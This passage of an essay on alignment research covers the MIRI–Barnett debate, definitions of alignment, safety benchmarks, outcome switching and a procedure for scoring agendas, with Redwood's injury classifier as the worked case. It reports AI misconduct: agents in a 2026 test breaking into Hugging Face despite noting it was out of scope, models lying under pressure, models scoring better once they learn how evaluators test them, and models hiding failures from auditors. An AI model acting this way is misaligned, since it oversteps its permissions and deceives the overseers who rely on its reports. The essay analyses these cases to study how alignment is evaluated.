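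In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky says the story is about how much information human values contain, which matters because an AI would have to *want* all of it. The text fits both this reading and Barnett's, in which the story illustrates how hard it is to state what you want in a form a machine can use. The Outcome Pump has no mind, so it can neither understand the user nor care, and the story doesn't show whether Yudkowsky thought it would be harder to make an AI understand or to make it care.

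Other readers had taken such stories to be about understanding well before GPT-4. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* summarises a 2020 interview in which Garfinkel discussed the idea that nuanced preferences would make it hard to build a machine "that can understand how to obey them". Garfinkel was doubtful, because machine learning had already produced systems that recognise faces and fly helicopters, skills that nobody can specify precisely either. MIRI may have meant something else, but the critics' reading was already in circulation before language models succeeded.

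Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supports part of each side's account. Bostrom writes that an AI told to make people happy might know that it wasn't meant to drug them and do it anyway, because its goal is the one in its code. This is the MIRI staff's point about caring. But Bostrom also says that programmers would somehow have to define happiness in terms a computer can use, and that they couldn't wait until the AI could understand their intentions, because by then it would resist having its goals changed.

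*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) argues that building a system that understands human intentions isn't enough, since people understand what evolution "intended" sex for and use contraceptives anyway. It also says that specifying human values by hand is "difficult if not impossible". In 2023 Soares defended himself by quoting the paper's abstract, which said that even a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. That sentence is missing from the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), which said that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor". Soares was probably quoting the version revised in 2016. The 2015 introduction does make the point about understanding, so he hadn't invented it in hindsight, but the original abstract put specification first, as Barnett would expect.

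The paper didn't treat specification as hopeless, however. It says that nobody can write down rules for recognising a cat in a video, but people can train a system to do it, and something similar might work for values. Soares then lists what could go wrong. For example, a system that knew its training examples were ambiguous might spend a week asking its operators about wind patterns and another about elevation, and the programmers might lose interest before it asked whether happy people need to have brains. Today's language models don't make that kind of mistake. But in the next section Soares suggests that a system with a good enough model of people might already know the answer, and that the difficulty would be getting it to use that knowledge in the right way.

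MIRI's formal plans also emphasized specification. Its 2014 agenda, the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, called a solution to value learning "vital". In the second agenda, Taylor and colleagues (2016) described two broad approaches: making it easier to specify intended goals as objective functions, and making systems that avoid serious harm even if the specification is imperfect.

### What the texts settle

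The texts show that MIRI had long distinguished understanding from caring, as its staff said. They document well that MIRI considered caring a hard part of the problem, but not that MIRI considered it the only hard part, since MIRI also treated specifying values as a serious problem in its own right. Bensinger wrote in 2023 that he didn't think MIRI had ever considered a function like Barnett's an important part of alignment. That is hard to reconcile with the 2016 agenda, unless he meant only a function that people consult and not one that an AI pursues.

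Bensinger acknowledged that MIRI's staff got the timing wrong. He and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at science in general. The timing matters because, on Bostrom's account, an AI's understanding of human values would come too late to help. According to one reviewer of Barnett's post, people in 2007 thought that only a superintelligence could extract human values in a convenient form and that such a system would kill them, but by 2023 a chatbot could do it safely.

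It is unclear from the old texts how much this helps. One reply to Barnett was that a short program could already get moral advice by dialling a random phone number, and nobody thinks that solves alignment. Another commenter answered that a language model is more like an adviser who shares the AI's own train of thought and can keep up with every decision. This is an advantage if the AI's decisions depend on the advice, but an incident from July 2026 suggests that they may not. During a test, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, agents recognised that the attack was unintended and took part anyway. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

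Soares did not expect the next models to pass a test relevant to whether models can specify values well enough for a superintelligence. The test is to train a model only on text from before 1990, ask it what superintelligent machines should do, and see whether it proposes something like having them work out what people would want if they knew more. He admitted that this was only loosely related to the ability he cared about, but it does require more than common sense about burning buildings.

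A year later Barnett said he had worded the post carelessly. He restated his main point, which was now that many people around 2015 had expected AI to pursue a badly worded goal to its literal extreme, and that language models mostly don't. This claim about behaviour is easier to defend, but it moves away from the original question of what MIRI had said.

### From friendly AI to low failure rates

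Much of the argument was about which problem the word "alignment" refers to. Before the word was in use, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) discussed designing a "benevolent" AI. MIRI later adopted "alignment" in coordination with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, partly because "friendly" made the problem sound like only a matter of choosing good values. MIRI's 2014 agenda called a system aligned if it was smarter than people and reliably pursued goals that were good for them.

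In 2018 Paul Christiano's post *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* proposed a narrower meaning, often called intent alignment, in which an AI is aligned with a person if it "is trying to do what" the person wants. Christiano's example is an assistant that buys apples because it thinks its employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned but mistaken. This definition affects how much the GPT-4 evidence counts as progress on alignment. Soares in 2015 included finding out what people value in the problem, but under Christiano's definition a model that gets better at this has mainly become more competent, and may be no more aligned than before.

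*What is ambitious value learning?*, also from 2018, named this distinction five years before Barnett's post. It uses "specification problem" for the task of defining the behaviour people would want, even by an impractical method that assumes infinite computing power, and "the full AI safety problem" for the task of producing that behaviour.

The meaning most users would now recognise came from chatbot developers. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used human feedback to align GPT-3 with "user intent", and judged the result largely by which answers people preferred. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Developers have since added tests for deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour, and often report alignment as a low rate of failure on them. Philosophers still use the word in its broad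 sense, as *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) does.

Suppose a company says alignment is going well because its new model misbehaved in none of 10,000 test scenarios, while the previous one misbehaved in 50. If alignment means a low rate of bad behaviour in tests, the statement is true. But a model with a true failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, and at ten million tasks a day, it would misbehave about 3,000 times. That estimate assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use and that the model doesn't behave better because it recognises them.

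Under Christiano's definition, the same result only weakly supports the company's statement, because the model may have behaved well for some reason other than trying to do what people want. Under MIRI's 2014 definition, the support is weaker still, because nobody has tested a superintelligence. A company could avoid the problem by saying "our model misbehaved less in our tests".

### What safety benchmarks measure

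Even a falling failure rate may reflect something other than better alignment. To examine this, Richard Ren and colleagues collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning in *Safetywashing*. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that best captured the differences between models. It accounted for about three-quarters of the variation, so they used it as a measure of general capability. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

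The correlation with capability was about 0.8 for ETHICS, which tests moral judgement, and for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A company could therefore raise both scores by building a more capable model in the usual way and present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. On tests of dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, more capable models tended to score worse on safety. Measures of bias had a much weaker relationship with capability.

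The choice of formula can make a large difference. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common measure is the Brier score, the average of

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability that an answer is right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Suppose one model is right half the time and always says 50%, and another is right nine times in ten and always says 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.25 and the second 0.09. The Brier score rewards the second model for knowing more. Ren and colleagues found that it followed capability very closely, whereas a measure of calibration error alone hardly did.

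The ETHICS result bears directly on Barnett's dispute with MIRI. If moral judgement improves along with the rest of a model's knowledge, this supports Barnett's view that value identification is easier than people feared. But it also supports Yudkowsky's view that such knowledge comes with general intelligence and is little evidence of the model's goals.

A benchmark that correlates highly with capabilities can still be useful, because a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better in that respect, whatever the cause. The correlation could also partly reflect safety work, since the companies that build the most capable models may also spend the most on safety. A low correlation isn't evidence that a benchmark measures safety, because random numbers would have one too. The study is most useful for deciding who should get credit for a higher score. If ordinary capabilities research would have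 raised the score anyway, safety researchers can't cite the increase as evidence that their agenda is working.

In 2025 members of the same group published the MASK benchmark, which separates honesty from accuracy. They first asked a model a question neutrally to find out what it believed, then pressured it to say something else and checked whether it contradicted itself. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and many leading models often lied under pressure. A truthfulness score that combined accuracy and honesty could have gone up while honesty stayed the same.

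A model's safety score can also rise without the model becoming safer or more capable in general. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a 2026 experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues, who trained models on texts describing how evaluators test AI. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. The paper also cites work by Jha and colleagues showing that improving one kind of alignment can make another worse, which is a good reason to say which kind a score measures.

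### Is alignment nearly solved?

Some researchers now think the main problem is close to solved. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, published in early 2026, reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment research.

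One of the optimists' arguments is that language models learn a good deal about human values from the human writing they are trained on, before anyone tries to align them. The most impressive systems of the late 2010s learned by trial and error in games, and it wasn't clear how anyone would teach them human values. Dario Amodei goes further and says that language models inherit humanlike motivations from human writing. If he is right, this is evidence that models care about human values as well as understand them, though people disagree about how to tell whether a model cares.

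The other main argument is that developers can fail and try again. Many people used to expect that the first dangerous AI would leave no second chance. Garriga-Alonso argues that no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because models cost a great deal to build, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far progressed smoothly from one to the next. Researchers can also practise on "model organisms", models they deliberately make misaligned to study them.

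This argument is strong when people notice a failure and survive it, as with the Hugging Face break-in, which developers could learn from. It is much weaker when a model hides its failures, because developers don't know there is anything to correct. It also depends on the next model not being so much more capable that people don't survive the first serious failure.

Some of the sceptics quoted by Transformer work on alignment themselves. Jan Leike, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that developers can improve their safeguards gradually, but said they were "still doing alignment 'on easy mode'" because models weren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, said basic scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, but still thought that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. Stuart Russell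 thought safe AI was possible, but that companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. He thought they wouldn't do this without regulation.

The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Most of the reported progress is in understanding values, following instructions and catching mistakes in models that people can still supervise, while most of the worry is about models that people can't supervise. The warnings that OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic published later in 2026 don't show that the optimists' arguments were wrong, but neither developer described its position as "nearly solved".

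### A job that may never end

Other critics think it is a mistake to ask whether alignment is solved. *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* compares alignment to raising children, staying married and keeping peace between countries, which people can do well or badly but which no research result completes. On this view, alignment is also ongoing, because the people whose values matter disagree with one another and because both they and the AI will change.

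*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* adds that AI may change the values people judge it by. If everyone talks to AI systems all day, people may become more willing to let those systems act on their own, and behaviour that once counted as misaligned will become acceptable. The paper also argues that a system made of aligned parts isn't necessarily aligned. In a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues, teams of agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria, even though all the agents used models trained to follow the same principles. The paper therefore objects to MIRI's position that AI development should stop until someone has solved alignment, which it argues may never happen.

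A commenter on the category-mistake essay made the good point that if someone built a system generally competent at managing and renegotiating these relationships, it would be fair to call that system the solution. Christiano's definition also avoids some of the difficulty, because an assistant that is trying to do what you want can adjust when you change your mind. Such changes are a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to write human values down once and build them in, which Soares was already advising against in 2015.

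People can tell whether they are doing a job well even if it never ends. Keeping a city's water clean is permanent work, but engineers can finish a treatment plant, and inspectors can count how many samples failed this year. Researchers who describe alignment as a permanent process should be able to name similar milestones and measures in their own work, because without them they have only postponed the goal indefinitely.

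## Rules against outcome switching, and a procedure for scoring an agenda

Medical researchers and psychologists have struggled with shifting goals for much longer than alignment researchers have. They have written rules against it, and some have measured how well the rules work. The temptation to shift goals is similar in alignment research, although most of their cases involve a single study rather than an agenda that lasts for years.

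In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr named one form of outcome switching HARKing, or hypothesizing after the results are known. Suppose a researcher predicts that a new training method will make a model less deceptive. It doesn't, but the model's answers turn out shorter, so the researcher writes the paper as if shorter answers had been the prediction. The finding may be real, but the researcher took the hypothesis from the same data the paper presents as confirming it, and readers never learn that the first prediction failed.

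Outcome switching means replacing a study's planned main measure with another after seeing the results. A drug trial has a primary outcome, which researchers are supposed to use to judge whether the drug works, and usually several secondary ones. If the team planned to count heart attacks, found no difference, and then presented blood pressure as the main result, it has switched outcomes. With enough measures to choose from, even a useless drug will probably look good on one of them.

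### What the rules achieved

The main defence against outcome switching is preregistration. Laws in many countries now require trial teams to enter their planned outcomes in a public, time-stamped registry. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, comparing each paper with the protocol or registry entry from before the trial began. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, guidelines that require authors to report every planned outcome and explain any change.

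The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 unplanned outcomes without declaring them, more than five per trial. Goldacre's team wrote correction letters about 58 of the 67 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. Editors at the *New England Journal* said there wasn't space to report every planned outcome, although its papers included about three undeclared extra outcomes each. They also said interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which took the auditors between one and seven hours per trial.

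The audit had no comparison group of journals without such rules, so it can't show how much the rules helped. It also didn't assess whether any switch changed a trial's conclusion. But it is good evidence that a journal can endorse a rule without enforcing it.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared trials from before and after registration became standard, using 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). All of the later trials had registered before publication and none of the earlier ones had. Twelve of the later trials found a benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so the two groups might have looked much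 alike if researchers had been free to choose the outcome afterwards.

Registration may not have caused this drop, however. Every later trial registered and no earlier one did, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin argue against some of the alternatives, noting for example that the share of trials that used a placebo barely changed. But they accept that ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to help, and they make no causal claim. Also, 12 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the registry, so those teams must have registered after they started. Registering late could still have stopped them from switching outcomes at the end, but it is a weaker safeguard than fixing the outcome in advance.

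Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, studied a stricter rule in psychology. In a registered report, reviewers assess the question and the method, and the journal decides whether to publish, before anyone knows the results. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of 71 registered reports and 96% of 152 randomly chosen ordinary papers. Researchers may choose this format for ideas they doubt, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. Scheel's team says only that less publication bias and fewer false positives are a plausible factor.

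The 96% is suspicious even without the comparison. Studies with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect would support only 80% of their hypotheses even if every hypothesis were true. Scheel notes in *Positive result rates in psychology* that psychology studies are notorious for having a low chance of detecting real effects, and lists HARKing among the likely reasons so few failures appear in print.

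### Changing a goal on the record

None of these rules forbids a change of plan. Under CONSORT, authors should report "any changes to trial outcomes after the trial commenced, with reasons", and Goldacre's team counted a switch as correct reporting if the authors declared it. Some editors missed this, including those at *Annals of Internal Medicine*, who protested that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship" even though nobody had proposed banning changes.

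The usual way to declare a change is to publish a dated amendment that gives the old wording, the new wording and the reason, and to keep the old version available. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps past versions of each entry, which the auditors used to see what a team had planned before its trial began. The auditors followed the same rule when they added two outcomes at the end of their own study. They said that neither was in the original protocol and explained why they wanted them.

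An amendment to a research agenda might read: "3 March 2027. Our goal was to detect lies by any language model. We now limit it to factual statements, because we cannot tell what a model believes about matters of taste. We have seen results from two of our five models." Researchers who announce a new goal often don't say what results they have already seen, but readers need to know this to judge whether the change could be a reaction to them. Changing a goal after seeing results may still be wise, since results often show that a goal was a bad one, but the old goal should then count as missed.

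Amendments work only if there is one plan to amend. For one trial, Goldacre's team found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol. A research group can similarly state different goals in a founding paper, a grant application and a blog post, and later point to whichever it came closest to achieving.

### Attempts in AI

Workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tried a version of registered reports in 2020 and 2021, in which reviewers judged proposals before researchers ran the experiments. This order is harder to enforce in machine learning than in medicine, because a researcher can train a small model over a weekend and register a prediction after seeing the result, whereas nobody can secretly run a ten-year heart trial before registering it.

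*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a much broader code of eight principles. Researchers would preregister their hypotheses, publish their failures, and commission at least one hostile replication of any major safety claim. The requirements would rise with the stakes, so someone with an early idea would have to label conjectures, list uncertainties, and disclose conflicts of interest, while anyone whose claim justifies deploying a system would have to follow all eight principles. To discourage superficial compliance, a lottery would choose which important claims are independently checked, so a lab couldn't avoid checks on its strongest claims by presenting them as less important.

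Navaie's evidence suggests that alignment needs such a code, but it is limited. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its main claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Navaie also scored eight well-known papers against the code, and none earned any points for full reporting, which includes reporting failures. A second person scored three of the papers and agreed with 83% of the ratings. This shows that people can apply the code, but Navaie acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether it improves research.

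The proposal also makes the kind of silent redefinition it is meant to prevent, presumably by accident. Its eighth principle is "epistemic hygiene" in the first list but "decision relevance" in the scoring rubric, with different requirements and no explanation. Navaie also writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but the accompanying table gives three of the four groups between 0.75 and 1 out of 2.

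Getting labs to adopt the code is also difficult, because a lab that follows it while others don't takes on burdens that its competitors avoid. Navaie suggests that conferences could make compliance a condition of acceptance, and that funders could spend 5–10% of their safety budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims. Even if every lab adopted the code, it would apply to only one claim at a time, so every paper in an agenda could comply while the goal drifted from one paper to the next.

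### Should auditing have a score?

Samuel Marks, who worked on Anthropic's auditing game, wants alignment auditing researchers to share a measure of progress. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks proposes that their job is to build tools that raise an AI agent's success rate at finding hidden problems in a standard set of test models.

Marks complains that alignment researchers often can't say what they are trying to do or whether it is working. New people don't know what to work on, nobody can tell which approaches are working, and the field defers to a few prominent thinkers. People who design more efficient training methods avoid this problem because they have metrics that everyone accepts. If alignment had a shared score, researchers who had built a tool for comparing two versions of a model could give it to an auditing agent and see whether the agent won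 more often with it.

Marks acknowledges that there was only one good test model for open-ended audits, so Anthropic's team had to use it both to develop its agents and to evaluate them. Building that model took eight to twelve person-months. Marks also fears that researchers will develop methods that work only on planted problems, and suggests adding models with natural faults, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered its users.

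One commenter objected strongly that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics" because they lead people astray. In the commenter's view, junior researchers should try to understand misalignment better than anyone else, rather than optimize a proxy that somebody else designed. The biggest advances are the hardest to specify beforehand. Predicting which open problems in biology natural selection would solve was about as hard as coming up with the theory. The commenter thought it appropriate for newcomers to alignment to be unsure what to work on, because the field is confusing.

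Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, but replied that a critic should explain what is wrong with the particular metric defended in the post. Marks also argued that a real insight ought to let people do something they couldn't do before, as when atomic physicists built the bomb in 1945.

This answers the general objection. But Marks concedes that a bad metric does harm, so it matters a great deal whether this one is good, and the list of missing pieces suggests that nobody could know yet. Another commenter made the more specific criticism Marks had asked for. Even if an audit found the planted problem every time, this commenter would hesitate to call a new model aligned after it passed, because a model working against its auditors would exploit any blind spots they had. A third commenter expected most methods to score close to 0% or 100% on any given test model. If that is right,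 an average hides the interesting information, and it would be better to list the test models on which every tool has failed so far.

Marks also expects the test models to change as AI develops. If the success rate rises from 40% to 60% over three years while the tests change, nobody can tell how much of the increase is progress. Reporting scores on both the old and new tests would solve most of this problem, for the same reason that trial registries keep old protocols.

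### A scoring procedure

An assessor can apply the same principles to a whole agenda in four steps.

1. Record the original goal. Copy its exact wording, and note the source, the date, the condition for success and the deadline. Write "none stated" where that is true. If several documents from the same period give different goals, record all of them.
2. Log every change. Note the date, the old and new wording, the reason, where the researchers announced it, and which results they had already seen. Include key words that changed their meaning and goals that vanished from later papers.
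3. Score each version of the goal separately as met, partly met, not met, not yet due or impossible to tell. Give the evidence and date the verdict.
4. Compare the problems. Would solving the new one contribute more to the ultimate aim than solving the old one? Would it still help with the old one?

The scores shouldn't be added up, because success on an easy revised goal would then cancel out failure on a hard original one.

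The two questions in the fourth step can have different answers. If the new problem matters more but wouldn't help with the old one, the researchers have started a second agenda, perhaps a better one, and the old goal remains open. If the new problem matters less but would help with the old one, it may be a useful stepping stone, and the assessor should ask when the researchers plan to return to the old problem. If it matters less and wouldn't help, the switch is what Lakatos called a degenerating problem-shift.

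### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research's project on injuries in stories is a convenient test of the procedure because it was short and the researchers later published their own assessment of it. Redwood was worried about AI systems that almost always behave well and then do something catastrophic, so it chose an artificial task to practice making failures extremely rare. A language model reads three sentences of fan fiction and generates a fourth. A second model, the classifier, estimates the chance that someone is injured in the new sentence and rejects the sentence if that chance is too high. The first model keeps generating sentences until one passes.

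The researchers hoped to perfect the classifier through adversarial training, in which people look for injuries it misses and it then trains on those examples. They let attackers write anything, unlike the image researchers, who limited how much attackers could change the pixels.

Redwood publicly stated its original goal in September 2021, several weeks into the project. It first wanted a classifier good enough that nobody could find a prompt with a noticeable chance of getting an injury past it. The filtered stories also had to be about as good as unfiltered ones. Redwood gave no deadline and said it was unsure exactly how low the failure rate should be. In a second stage, it planned to train a story-writing model that needed no filter.

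**The results.** The main measurements come from the final version of the project's paper, by Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 in a random sample | 2 | 2 |
| Average time to find a miss, with a special tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a miss, without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
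| Quality of filtered stories (50% means no loss) | 49.3% | 49.4% |

The classifier did very well on the random sample, mostly because the researchers had set it to reject any sentence to which it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. In the abstract of the first version, from May 2022, Ziegler and colleagues reported that filtering reduced unsafe sentences from 2.4% to 0.003%. They correctly attributed this reduction to the baseline classifier, which had no adversarial training, but a hurried reader could easily have credited the new technique. The sample was also too small to show whether the technique helped. A classifier that misses two injuries in one such sample might average anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 misses per sample over many samples, so the test would probably not have detected even a halving of the failure rate.

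Adversarial training doubled the time contractors needed to beat the classifier, but with the tool they could still do it in under half an hour. One of the researchers later spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of injury at 0.1% and let the sentence through.

By May 2022 Redwood had dropped the second stage. It disclosed this and explained that developers could probably make filtering efficient enough that a model without a filter would add little. The more important change came in the final version of the paper, where Ziegler and colleagues wrote that preventing every catastrophic failure might be impossible with current techniques and proposed two proxies: the failure rate on examples designed to fool the classifier, and the difficulty of finding new ones. They disclosed this change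 and gave a reason, but only after seeing their results, and they set no target for either proxy. They also replaced the 0.003% in the abstract with the times from the table.

The project did not meet its original goal, but it did meet the condition about story quality. On the two proxies, the classifier improved against attacks like those it had trained on, but no target was set, so it is impossible to tell whether it improved enough.

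The original goal of the robust injury classifier project was, in effect, to make new failures so hard to find that nobody could find one, so the difficulty of finding one is a good proxy. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Ziegler (2022) proposed that the next project use tasks in which only a capable model could cause the catastrophe. A classifier that lets an injury through may not have understood the sentence, so a bigger model would do better without anyone learning much about alignment. That is a strong reason to change the task. However, the team also moved to tasks that a computer can check automatically, and the original project had aimed partly to avoid a catastrophe that is hard to define formally. Success on the new tasks would therefore help with only part of the old problem.

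Ziegler's post, published in September 2022, four months after the first announcement, says that the project "fell well short" of its aim, that the tone of the announcement was "too positive", and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression. Redwood put a note saying so at the top of the announcement, where readers of the old claim would see it. Ziegler also suspected that some of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of the attacks.

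Ziegler also didn't present the failure as proof that adversarial training doesn't work, since mistakes in the project could explain it. For example, the team had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text. The contractors submitted borderline injuries, so the classifier never trained on blatant ones. One reader was very glad of the correction and hoped it would encourage others to admit when they had overstated something.

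### How scoring could go wrong

Researchers who expect to be scored may choose easy goals. Suppose one group sets ten goals, each with a 90% chance of success, and meets nine. Another sets ten with a 20% chance each and meets three. The first group has the better success rate, but the second did better than expected, and its three successes may be worth more. The record should include a forecast of each goal's chance of success, made before the work began and preferably by outsiders, since a group can make itself look good by understating its chances.

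A group whose goal was too vague to check will get "impossible to tell", which sounds better than the "not met" given to a group that set a specific goal and missed it. A fair rule is to give neither group credit, but to count only the second as having broken a promise.

The procedure could also put honest groups at a disadvantage. Redwood's record looks worse than it would have if the team had not reported the exploding eyes, and worse than that of a group that exaggerates and never corrects itself. If funders cut support after a published failure, groups will soon publish fewer failures. Registered reports avoid this problem because the journal agrees in advance to publish whatever the result. A funder could similarly promise to judge a group's next application by how well it carried out and reported its last project, and to treat silence after a deadline as a failure. Funders can also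 keep supporting a group that scores badly. Lakatos asked adherents of a struggling programme to admit its record, and that part of his advice still holds despite Feyerabend's objection.

It is hard to say who should score an agenda. The researchers know the work best but have the most at stake, and their critics may have a stake too. Goldacre and colleagues showed that careful outsiders can do it. At least three people checked each trial, and the team posted its coding sheets online for anyone to dispute. The team knows of two errors among the 756 discrepancies it reported. Expertise still matters, though. When editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* defended one trial, they confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended.

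The same journals decided whether to print letters about their own mistakes, and they rejected most of those letters. An agenda's funders and publishers have a similar conflict of interest, so they shouldn't control whether an assessment appears. A sympathetic assessor and a sceptical one could score the agenda separately and publish their disagreements. Both should write down the original goal before they read the results, because assessors can HARK too. The researchers should be able to correct errors of fact and publish a reply, but not veto the verdict.
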